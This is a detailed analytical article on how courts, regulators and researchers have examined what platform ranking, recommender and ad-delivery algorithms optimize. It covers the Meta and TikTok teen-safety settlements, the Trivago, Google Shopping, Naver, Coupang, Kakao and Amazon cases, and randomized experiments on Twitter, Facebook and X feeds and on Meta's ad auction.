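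The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18. They include a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop notifications overnight and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and remove cosmetic surgery filters. It must keep and improve its content protections for teenagers and offer them a non-personalized feed. None of the listed terms specifies what the ordinary feed may maximize.

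A daily time limit constrains the old objective, but it weakens Meta's incentive to increase time spent only for the heaviest users. Suppose the limit is two hours, and without it one teenager would spend 90 minutes a day on Instagram and another would spend three hours. Meta would gain nothing from making the second teenager's feed more compelling after two hours, but it would still gain from keeping the first on the app for another half hour.

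The non-personalized feed comes closer to addressing the ranking, but teenagers have to choose it. "Non-personalized" also describes the data a feed uses, not its goal. A list of the country's most-commented posts, identical for everyone, might well satisfy the term while still rewarding posts that start arguments.

The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. The advocacy group argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers and will continue to, and it estimates that the payments amount to about ten days' profit a year. It welcomes the new protections but doubts that Meta can be trusted to identify which users are children.

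The settlement's independent auditor may matter more than the optional feed. The auditor gets wide access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta must also stop making misleading statements about its safety features, so if it claimed that the feed protected teenagers from certain posts, the auditor could check whether the ranking did so. But if the auditor found that the feed simply maximized watch time, none of the listed terms would prohibit that.

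TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September 2026, three days before the first jury trial of a state's claims against it was due to start. Alabama had alleged that the recommender system's highly specific selection of videos was addictive and that TikTok knew of the harm. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) describes terms much like Meta's, including a two-hour limit, a night-time ban and an optional non-personalized feed. TikTok will also prompt teenagers to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. The state could receive up to $300 million if certain conditions are met (CBS News, *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*).

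The reported settlement terms do not change the objective of TikTok's default feed, although the lawsuit was based on that feed. Because the case settled before trial, no jury examined Alabama's evidence of what TikTok knew. The company said its priority had always been a safe and positive space.

### The users TikTok left on the old feed

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender system to stop it from flooding users with harmful videos, but left about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of a confidential TikTok review from March 2023 that describes this test. According to Bloomberg, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement.

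One of the users in the control group was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. The protections "did not take effect on this user by design". The review covers the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. It classified 73% as having themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but not breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% as breaking the rules.

Companies normally hold back a control group, and without one they can't easily tell whether a safety change has made anyone safer. The outcome TikTok measured matters more. If Bloomberg's account is right, the company thought it needed to know how much engagement the safety change would lose. But it gave the change to 90% of its users while the test ran, so it does not seem to have made the launch depend on the answer, the way Zuckerberg would have with downstream MSI.

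Comparing what the two groups saw would show how much the new feed reduced such videos on average, and would be much better evidence than one user's viewing history. The review still cannot establish that the new feed would have saved the teenager's life.

*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two senators asked TikTok in August to release the review in full and explain why the control groups included minors. New York's attorney general then added claims about the test to an existing lawsuit against the company. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) notes that these claims rely on Bloomberg's report, so they do not corroborate it independently. TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience" but denied that this makes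 the platform less safe for them. The denial is true if their feeds are compared with their own earlier feeds, but it is hard to defend if they are compared with other users' feeds, unless the safety change did not work.

New York also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, versions of its safety tools that did nothing. One of the tools, Algo Refresh, is supposed to reset a person's recommendations (Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). If true, this is worse than using an ordinary control group, because these users had asked for protection and believed they had it.

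### Selective quotation and missing records

Meta has repeatedly said that the lawsuits against it rely on cherry-picked quotations. It has a point, because lawyers on either side could accurately quote one of Haugen's documents and leave a jury with opposite impressions. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, discusses this document, a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?". The employee who wrote it answered "Probably" and called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", but also argued that ranking made people share less about themselves and let bad content spread further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

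A slideshow like this is one person's opinion and deserves less weight than a decision by someone who could change the feed. The warnings also come disproportionately from staff whose job was to look for problems. The warnings may still be right, but these employees' memos will contain more about harm than about what users gained.

Reading more of the documents would help, but Meta has most of them. Cameron and colleagues left two parts of an internal series explaining MSI out of the published set because those parts contained sensitive information about Meta. Some of the most useful evidence may no longer exist. One employee lamented the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did.

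The records staff did keep have usually reached the public late. Facebook's 2018 ranking weights became public in 2021, after the company had decided to set the most notorious of them to zero. TikTok wrote its review only after journalists asked about teen safety, and the public learned of the 2021 test five years after it began.

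## Ranking code and search data examined by courts and competition authorities

Company documents can show what staff wanted a ranking to do, but not which item it puts first. In a few cases, courts and competition authorities have examined the ranking itself, by giving experts the code or by collecting large numbers of search results. The most detailed examination took place in an Australian trial, where two experts disagreed about how much the fees a hotel website would earn affected which offer it selected.

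### Trivago and the "best price"

Trivago compares hotel prices from online booking sites. It advertised on Australian television that it would help people find their "ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website showed one offer in large green type, which the court called the *Top Position Offer*. Other offers appeared in smaller type or behind a button marked "More Deals". Trivago was free for travellers and charged booking sites a fee, the *cost per click*, each time someone clicked on one of their offers. The sites bid against one another on the size of this fee, and Trivago did not display an offer if the bid was below a minimum.

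The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued Trivago in August 2018. The Federal Court of Australia's liability judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), covers December 2016 to September 2019. Trivago admitted that its "best price" advertising had been misleading but contested the claim about the offer highlighted in green. The ACCC argued that the page design implied to travellers that this offer was either the cheapest or better in some other way. Price records could show that it often wasn't the cheapest, but whether Trivago had chosen it for some other merit depended on how the algorithm worked.

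The algorithm gave every offer a *composite score*, and the highest score won the green position. The inputs included the room price, the hotel's past prices and clicks, and a quantity called *gain*:

gain = predicted chance of a click × cost per click × priority modifier

The priority modifier adjusted a booking site's bid up or down. If an offer had a 5% chance of attracting a click, a fee of $2 and a modifier of 1, its gain was 10 cents, roughly what Trivago could expect to earn by showing it. The composite score therefore combined the price, which travellers care about, with Trivago's expected revenue. None of the inputs described the room on offer, including whether it came with breakfast or free cancellation.

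### Two experts and one algorithm

Trivago's expert, the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, had the weights the algorithm gave each input. Victor Bajanov, an analyst who testified for the ACCC, did not have them at first and worked them out from Trivago's data. That made little difference, because the two agreed about the formula and their dispute was over what it meant for an input to be important.

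Bajanov trained a statistical model to predict which offer would win and measured how much each input contributed to the prediction. Parkes changed the inputs one at a time and recorded how the winner changed.

| Relative importance in choosing the top offer | Bajanov | Parkes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

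An invented formula shows how both could be right. In this example, an offer's score is 300 minus the room price, plus four times the fee. Offer A has a price of $200 and a fee of $1, so it scores 104. Offer B has a price of $201 and a fee of $3, so it scores 111 and wins. If booking sites know that a $240 offer has no chance, they will all charge about $200, and the fee will decide almost every contest. Price will then seem to hardly matter in a model fitted to the winning offers. But if B's price rises to $209, its score falls to 103 and it loses. Price has little visible effect in the data because it matters so much to the score that sites avoid charging a different one.

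Parkes described the fee as a tiebreaker between similarly cheap offers. The judge, Mark Moshinsky, doubted that "tiebreaker" was the right word when the green offer cost much more than the cheapest one. He did not choose between the methods, because they addressed different questions and the fee was "a very significant factor" even on Parkes's figures.

Access to the code may not settle what an algorithm optimizes. The formula had about a dozen inputs and both experts understood it, yet one put the importance of the room price at about 1% and the other at about 50%. An inspector first has to decide whether to explain the results that occurred or to predict what would happen if something changed. Bajanov's question, about past results, seems more relevant to a traveller who has already paid too much, while a booking site deciding what to charge would want Parkes's prediction.

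### How often Trivago passed over a cheaper offer

The experts agreed on the results. In Trivago's data for four cities on three days, the green offer was more expensive than another available offer in 66.8% of listings. The difference was often small, as the green offer was within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. In the remaining 11.3%, it was more than 10% above the cheapest price. When Trivago did not choose the cheapest offer, the one it chose came with a higher fee to Trivago 95.9% of the time.

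Parkes argued that a higher fee might help travellers. A booking site can afford to bid more if people who click on its offer tend to book, and they may book because the offer is good. The fee would then be a proxy for quality. To test this, he searched the website on three days in 2019 and compared the green offer with the cheapest in 85 listings where they differed by more than 1%. The two usually differed in features such as breakfast or cancellation terms, and where there was a statistically significant difference, it favoured the green offer.

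The judge did not accept the inference. Neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to bid, and Parkes had not valued the extra features, so nobody could say whether a feature such as free breakfast was worth the higher price. Parkes had also compared the green offer only with offers that Trivago displayed, which excluded any below the minimum bid. His theory is economically plausible, but to prove it Trivago would have needed evidence from the booking sites as well as its own code.

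### The ruling and the penalty

The court found that Trivago had misled travellers about the green offer throughout the period. The minimum bid alone made the "best price" claim misleading, because it could have kept the cheapest offer from appearing. Trivago had also displayed a higher price in red, often struck through, beside the green one, without making clear that the red price could be for a better category of room.

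From October 2017, Trivago users who moved their cursor over an information button could read that the "level of compensation provided by the booking sites" affected the choice. The judge found this wording too opaque to correct the impression the page gave, partly because it didn't say that Trivago received the compensation.

The ruling is narrower than the regulator's description of it. ACCC chair Rod Sims said in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* that the rankings were "based primarily" on which booking sites would pay the most. The ACCC had argued this in court, but the judge found only that the fee was very significant. That finding was enough, because the green offer's prominence was misleading if Trivago had chosen it even partly for a reason that did not benefit the traveller.

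Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020, as the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads* reports. The Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed at most A$15 million, and the ACCC at least A$90 million.

By then the court had records for the whole period. Travellers had clicked about 57 million times on a green offer that wasn't the cheapest, 54% of all clicks on green offers. These clicks earned Trivago between A$53 million and A$58 million more than clicks on the cheapest offers would have, or about A$1 each. The parties estimated that travellers paid an extra A$37 million for their rooms, which the court reduced to about A$30 million to allow for cancelled bookings. About 3% of clicks led to a booking, so the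 average overpayment was roughly A$22 per booking before allowing for cancellations.

The penalty was therefore less than the extra revenue, although Trivago spent most of its Australian revenue on advertising and put its net income there at only A$6.7 million for 2017 to 2019. The court also banned it for five years from presenting a green offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it was neither. Trivago could still rank offers by fee if it stopped implying otherwise. Like RealPage's consent decree, the order left the company free to choose its algorithm's objective.

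### Google Shopping

The European Commission's case against Google shows how much an authority can prove from search results. Google ran its own comparison shopping service and decided where rival services appeared in its general search results. In 2017 the Commission fined it €2,424,495,000 for abusing its dominance. According to the summary of the decision by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024), Google displayed its own service prominently, in boxes with pictures and text, while rivals appeared only as plain blue links that Google's *adjustment algorithms* could move down the page.

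One of these algorithms, Panda, lowered the rank of sites with little original content. Its purpose was reasonable, since few people want search results full of copied pages. But comparison sites consist largely of product details taken from shops, so such a rule is likely to demote them however useful they are. Google's own comparison service also listed other companies' products, yet Google did not demote it in the same way.

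The Commission said it had analysed about 1.7 billion search queries, or 5.2 terabytes of results. It found that even the most highly ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. It combined this with evidence that the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on the second page received about 1%. After particular demotions, traffic to some rivals fell suddenly, by as much as 92% in one German case.

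None of this establishes what Google's ranking formula maximized. A rival could lose traffic because users did not want it and the algorithm correctly ranked it lower, and Google argued that its changes improved the results. The Commission answered that Google had not applied the same standard to its own service. It could show this without settling whether Panda measured quality well or proving that anyone had designed it to harm competitors.

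Google lost in the EU's General Court in 2021 and again in the Court of Justice on 10 September 2024. The General Court annulled one part of the decision but kept the fine. According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the Court of Justice held that favouring one's own service is not unlawful "as a general rule", but that Google's conduct was discriminatory. The Commission had ordered Google to position and display rivals using the same methods it used for itself, and left it to Google to decide how. Google chose to let rivals bid for places in the shopping boxes. Equal treatment under an auction may well favour whoever can pay most, which was the original complaint about Trivago.

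### Naver, Coupang and Kakao Mobility

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has brought three cases in which it obtained details of how a company had changed its ranking or matching rules.

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and a shopping search that lists products from its own marketplace and competing ones. In October 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) fined it about 26.7 billion won, nearly all of it over shopping. According to the KFTC, Naver had repeatedly adjusted the shopping algorithm since 2012, multiplying the scores of products on rival marketplaces by a weight below one and guaranteeing its own marketplace a minimum share of the results. The KFTC also found that Naver had simulated the effects of changes in advance.

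These are among the most direct evidence of a coded objective. Naver could argue that a quality rule only happens to favour it, but a reserved share of results is hard to explain as an estimate of what shoppers want. The KFTC also pointed out that the marketplace's share of the products displayed roughly doubled between 2015 and 2018, which is weaker evidence because the marketplace might have become more popular anyway. The Seoul High Court upheld the shopping decision in December 2022, and Naver appealed to the Supreme Court.

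Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, sells its own stock alongside products from independent sellers. In June 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced its finding that, between 2019 and 2023, Coupang had moved at least 64,250 of its own products up a ranking that shoppers would take to reflect sales and reviews. Coupang had pinned some products to fixed places and raised the scores of others. The KFTC also found that employees had written reviews of Coupang's own-brand goods. It later set the fine at about 162.8 billion won.

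Coupang replied that every shop decides what to put on its best shelves. That is true, but shops don't usually describe those shelves as a ranking. The KFTC treated the conduct as deceiving customers, which makes this case closer to Trivago's than to Google's, although both Coupang and Google had promoted their own products. Coupang challenged the decision in the Seoul High Court, which suspended the order to change its practices while the case continued but did not suspend the fine.

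Kakao Mobility's taxi app matches passengers with drivers, some of whom belong to the company's own franchise. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) fined the company in 2023 for favouring franchise drivers. The KFTC found that the app at first sent a franchise taxi within a certain distance even if an independent one was closer. In 2020 Kakao Mobility changed the rule to favour drivers who accepted a high proportion of the trips they were offered. Franchise drivers accepted about 70–80% of trips, and independent drivers about 10%.

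The second rule doesn't mention the franchise, and it has an obvious benefit for passengers, who don't want to wait while one driver after another refuses them. But the KFTC argued that the acceptance rates of franchise and independent drivers were not comparable, because the app assigned trips to franchise drivers automatically, while independent drivers saw the destination and could choose. The company also knew about the gap between the rates when it adopted the rule. In May 2025 the Seoul High Court annulled the KFTC's decision, and the KFTC appealed. The KFTC had good evidence of what the algorithm did, so the dispute was mainly about whether the reasons for it were good enough.

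### Tabelog's restaurant scores

In Japan's best-known case, Hanryumura, which runs a chain of barbecue restaurants, sued over a change to how Tabelog, a review website owned by Kakaku.com, scores restaurants. Tabelog gives each restaurant a score out of five that is not a simple average of its reviews. Hanryumura's scores fell after the calculation changed on 21 May 2019, and the company argued that the change marked down chains.

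Hanryumura persuaded the Tokyo District Court to make Kakaku.com disclose part of the algorithm, on condition that the restaurant company kept the details confidential. In June 2022 the court awarded Hanryumura ¥38.4 million, finding that Kakaku.com had abused its stronger bargaining position. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in January 2024. It accepted that Kakaku.com had a reasonable purpose in changing the scores, to bring them closer to what users would expect.

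A restaurant that loses customers after such a change has suffered a real loss, but almost any change to a ranking lowers somebody's position. If losing customers were enough for liability, Tabelog could hardly correct a flaw in its scores without becoming liable. A court therefore has to tell a correction from an unfair penalty, which is hard to do from the formula alone because it can show that chains lose points but not whether they should. Ideally, the court would also compare the scores before and after the change with an independent measure of diners' opinions, such as a survey of people who had eaten at both chains and independent restaurants.

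### Amazon's featured offer

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the page highlights one of them in the *featured offer*, formerly called the Buy Box. Most sales go through it. Amazon often competes for this spot itself, and it also charges other sellers for storage and delivery.

The European Commission suspected that Amazon's rules for choosing the featured offer favoured its own retail business and the sellers who used its logistics. Amazon settled the investigation in December 2022 without a finding against it. It promised to apply the same conditions to all sellers when making this choice, and to show a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted similar promises in November 2023. Both sets of promises provided for monitoring by an independent trustee.

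These promises restrict how Amazon treats sellers, but Amazon can still choose its criteria. If it scored every seller on delivery speed, it would be treating them all alike, but sellers who pay for its warehouses might nearly always score highest. The same problem arose with Kakao Mobility. The EU commitments address part of this problem by requiring Amazon to use non-discriminatory rules for its Prime delivery programme and to let sellers choose their own carriers.

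Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has objected to something different, which is Amazon's use of the featured offer to control other sellers' prices. (Project Nessie, by contrast, concerned Amazon's own prices.) The Bundeskartellamt (2025) described the mechanism in a preliminary assessment, and Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* summarizes the final decision of February 2026. Amazon uses statistical models, machine learning and other methods to calculate changing price caps from current and past prices on its own site and elsewhere. It then applies three rules:

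- If a price is far above the cap, Amazon treats it as an error and removes the offer.
- If a price is above the cap by less, the offer cannot be the featured one.
- If a price including shipping is above the lowest price at a competing online shop, the offer also cannot be featured.

Trivago was faulted for promoting offers that were not the cheapest, while the German authority objected to Amazon hiding offers that were too expensive. The authority's argument depends on how this affects competition outside Amazon, because hiding expensive offers would seem at first to help customers like Trivago's, who wanted low prices.

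Suppose a seller buys headphones for €40 and offers them on Amazon for €50. Amazon takes a 15% commission, which Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet* describes as common, and the seller makes €2.50. Another online shop then cuts its price to €45, and the seller has to match that price to stay in the featured offer. At €45, the commission is €6.75 and the seller loses €1.75 on each pair. It can sell at a loss, give up most of its sales or leave Amazon.

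The other shop gains little either, because Amazon's customers can now get the same price without going elsewhere, so it may not discount next time. The German petrol stations that began matching price cuts at once created the same disincentive. Whether this outweighs the immediate benefit to shoppers is an empirical question. The simulations by Xu and colleagues are a reason for caution, because rankings that served shoppers led to lower prices. But those simulations had no rival marketplace that the lower prices could discourage from discounting.

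In its preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt objected that Amazon set the price caps at its own discretion and that sellers could not see how it set them. The assessment relied on investigations that included a large survey of online sellers. The final decision permits price controls only in exceptional cases such as price gouging. Even then, Amazon must consider other criteria such as delivery speed, explain the mechanism in its terms, and tell an affected seller which price triggered the control and what the threshold was. This goes further than the general EU duty to disclose the main ranking parameters, because the seller learns the threshold that applied to its own product.

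The authority also ordered Amazon to give up €59 million, the estimated gain from the practice according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026). Amazon told Retail Insight Network that it would appeal and run its store as usual in the meantime. *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing for 26 January 2027.

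### Which questions needed the code

A deception case compares the algorithm with what the company told people, so the wording of the claim determines how much of the algorithm a court must examine. If Trivago had promised only the cheapest price, a list of prices would have been enough to disprove the claim. Because showing an offer in green also implied some other merit, the court had to know which inputs the score used. The most useful finding was that the code contained no measure of the room's quality.

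In a self-preferencing case, the authority has to show that the company treated its own products differently, and it may not need the weights to do so. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest changing one fact about a job applicant and running the screener again, and the same test would work well here. The authority could relabel a rival's product as Naver's own, leave everything else the same, and check whether its rank improves, as it should under the rules the KFTC described.

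Kakao Mobility's second rule would pass the same test, because a driver with a 10% acceptance rate gets the same treatment whether or not they belong to the franchise. The complaint is that the company chose a criterion on which its own drivers were bound to do better. Proving this requires evidence about why the company chose that criterion and whether a fairer one would have served passengers equally well. In the terms of US discrimination law, Naver's alleged rules were disparate treatment and Kakao Mobility's second rule was closer to disparate impact. This difference probably helps explain why the appeal court was harder to persuade about Kakao Mobility's rule.

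### Secrecy, changing code and learned components

The Australian court examined Trivago's algorithm despite its confidentiality, but outsiders would find it hard to check the result. The experts gave their evidence together in a closed courtroom, and the judge left the confidential details out of the published reasons. The public therefore knows the algorithm's inputs but not the formula that combined them.

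Trivago's priority modifier depended heavily on a *landing page score*, which Trivago had told the ACCC measured the quality of a booking site's web page. Neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score, and the company called no employee to explain it at the liability trial. The Federal Court of Australia therefore refused to accept that the score worked as described. At least before this judge, a company that says a component is benign has to prove what it does. Outside court, an inspector who receives the main program and a written description of its inputs could easily take the description on trust.

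Another difficulty is that code changes over time. The case covered almost three years, but the experts analysed data from only three days, all between December 2017 and April 2018. The data also lacked details of the rooms, so Parkes collected them from the live website in 2019, when Trivago might have been running a different version. Click records for the whole period provided much of the missing evidence about results, but they couldn't show whether the weights had stayed the same.

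A ranking that changes occasionally also leaves investigators better evidence than one that never changes, provided the company keeps the old versions. Tabelog altered its scores on a known date, so Hanryumura could compare its own restaurants before and after. Naver's adjustments gave the KFTC a series of decisions to examine, each of which someone had to propose and test.

Machine learning played a smaller part in these cases than their subject might suggest. Trivago's score used a predicted click rate, but the experts could treat that prediction as another input to a formula. The only learned model that caused much argument was the one Bajanov built to study the algorithm. Germany's Bundeskartellamt did not have to explain why Amazon's models set a particular cap, because it objected to what Amazon did to sellers who exceeded the cap. None of these authorities had to prove what a trained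 model had learned to favor. The Trivago experts disagreed even about a formula they could both read, which suggests that such proof would have been difficult.

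## Experiments that change what a feed or ad system optimizes

Both experts in the Trivago case understood the ranking formula but disagreed about how much the fee mattered. An experiment can settle some such questions by changing the ranking and measuring what happens. Researchers assign people to rankings at random, so the groups differ on average only in the ranking they get, and a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the ranking. Documents can't establish this effect, because a memo about a feed's harms records what somebody believed. The effect is also hard to isolate in market data, because a petrol brand that bought pricing software may have changed something else in the same month.

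Platforms constantly run such experiments, as TikTok did when it left some US users on an older feed. Outsiders have to get the platform's help, use a setting it offers to everyone, reorder posts in the user's browser, or buy ads. Some methods isolate the objective better than others. For example, switching a user to a chronological feed removes the engagement formula, but it also removes everything else the ranking software does, such as adding posts from strangers.

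### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

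This design compares two feeds for the same person, so it largely removes the effect of whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both feeds. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations moves the average from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

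| | Difference from chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. So the ranking gave people political tweets that kept them on the site but that they said they would rather not see. Across all tweets, however, readers slightly preferred the engagement feed, and it made them happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

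Milli and colleagues then tried a different objective on the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But this came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this side effect.

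This exercise isolates the objective well because the pool of tweets stays the same and only the scoring rule changes. But the pool was small, about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter had already picked roughly half of them for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other political side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study didn't test whether people would still like the new feed after using it for a week.

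### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta worked with outside academics on much larger experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and moved a random part of each group to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds. The change did not significantly affect how much people disliked the other party.

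A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Facebook's own data scientists had worried about the part of its formula that dealt with reshares. Without these posts, people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook's algorithm was not operating normally during the study, because Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit false and inflammatory posts. Using separate data, they estimated that misinformation's share of views fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force, and found that it rose again after Meta withdrew them. The study's finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed may therefore hold only for those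 months.

The random assignment was still sound, and the study correctly measured the effect of the algorithm that users had at the time. But it would be a mistake to treat that algorithm as the one Facebook normally runs. An inspector who relies on an experiment needs a dated record of every change to both versions of the feed, including the one that is supposed to stay the same.

Milli and colleagues point out a further limit of the null result on attitudes. If engagement ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and publishers will write more of them, and these posts will reach chronological feeds too. Experiments on individual users can't detect this effect, because moving a few thousand people to another feed doesn't change what everyone else writes. The Polish party that said Facebook's ranking had made its posts more negative was describing this effect.

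### Reordering posts on X

The X experiment in which the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right suggests another reason for caution about Meta's null result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, favorably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

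The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the algorithmic feed. This plausibly explains the asymmetry. Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off, for people who had mostly used it for years, so it could have missed an effect that had already happened.

Neither study shows which part of the ranking was responsible. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) came closer by moving only one kind of post and otherwise leaving X's ranking in place. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, it moved these posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers.

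People who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this to about three years of change in American attitudes. Two points is a small change for one person, and ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The researchers didn't need X's permission, and they tested a rule that a platform could add to its own scoring formula. They moved the posts directly and didn't change X's engagement weights, so the experiment doesn't establish that those weights cause the hostility.

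### How an ad auction chooses its audience

Ads are easier to experiment on, since anyone can buy one. When a platform has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta shows the ad with the highest total value:

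total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Meta's software bids on its behalf.

Suppose a landlord wants to advertise an apartment to everyone in a city. The software bids $4 a click, and the ad's quality is worth 0.01. Meta predicts a 2% chance that Ana will click and a 1% chance that Ben will.

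| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment ad's total value | 4 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.09 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Best competing ad | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Does the apartment ad appear? | Yes | No |

If Meta's model tends to predict more clicks from women, women will see most of the apartment ads, even though the landlord targeted both sexes equally. Competition can also skew who sees an ad, even when the predictions are the same for both sexes. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will mostly reach men. Nothing in the formula refers to sex or race, and the landlord can't see this happening.

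### Matched ads with different audiences

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested Facebook's ad delivery by buying sets of ads with the same targeting and varying either the budget or the content. Raising the budget from very small to large cut the male share of the audience from more than 55% to less than 45%. Changing the content had a much larger effect. Job ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black.

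Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers had to infer it from location. They used public voter records to choose Black voters in some areas and white voters in others, then used Facebook's report of where people saw the ad.

Those differences could have come from users' clicks, for example if men clicked on lumber jobs more often. So Ali and colleagues also ran ads with images that were almost completely transparent. People saw a blank space, but Facebook's software could still read the image, and the ads still went to stereotypically male or female audiences. Facebook's system must have been predicting relevance from the image before anyone reacted to it.

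Housing ads with identical targeting also reached different audiences, some about half Black and others nearly three-quarters Black. The researchers wrote these ads themselves, so the results don't measure how skewed delivery was for real landlords' ads. But they show that an advertiser who wanted a balanced audience might not get one, which matters legally because it shifts part of the responsibility from the advertiser to the platform.

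### The settlement over housing ads

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing, including in advertisements. The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and a formal charge in March 2019. In a separate settlement that month with fair housing groups, Facebook agreed to remove targeting options related to race, sex and other protected characteristics from housing ads, but the settlement did not address the ad auction.

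The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It alleged disparate impact, and also disparate treatment because Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time.

The amount Meta had to pay under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) was trivial for a company of its size, but the other terms were unusual. For housing ads, Meta had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) to bring the audience that saw each housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on how close the two audiences had to be. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the government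 could go back to court.

"Variance" here is not the usual statistical quantity. It is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the *impressions*, the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. The eligible shares count each user in proportion to the number of ads of any kind that they saw in the past 30 days. Take a hypothetical housing ad:

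| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible audience | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
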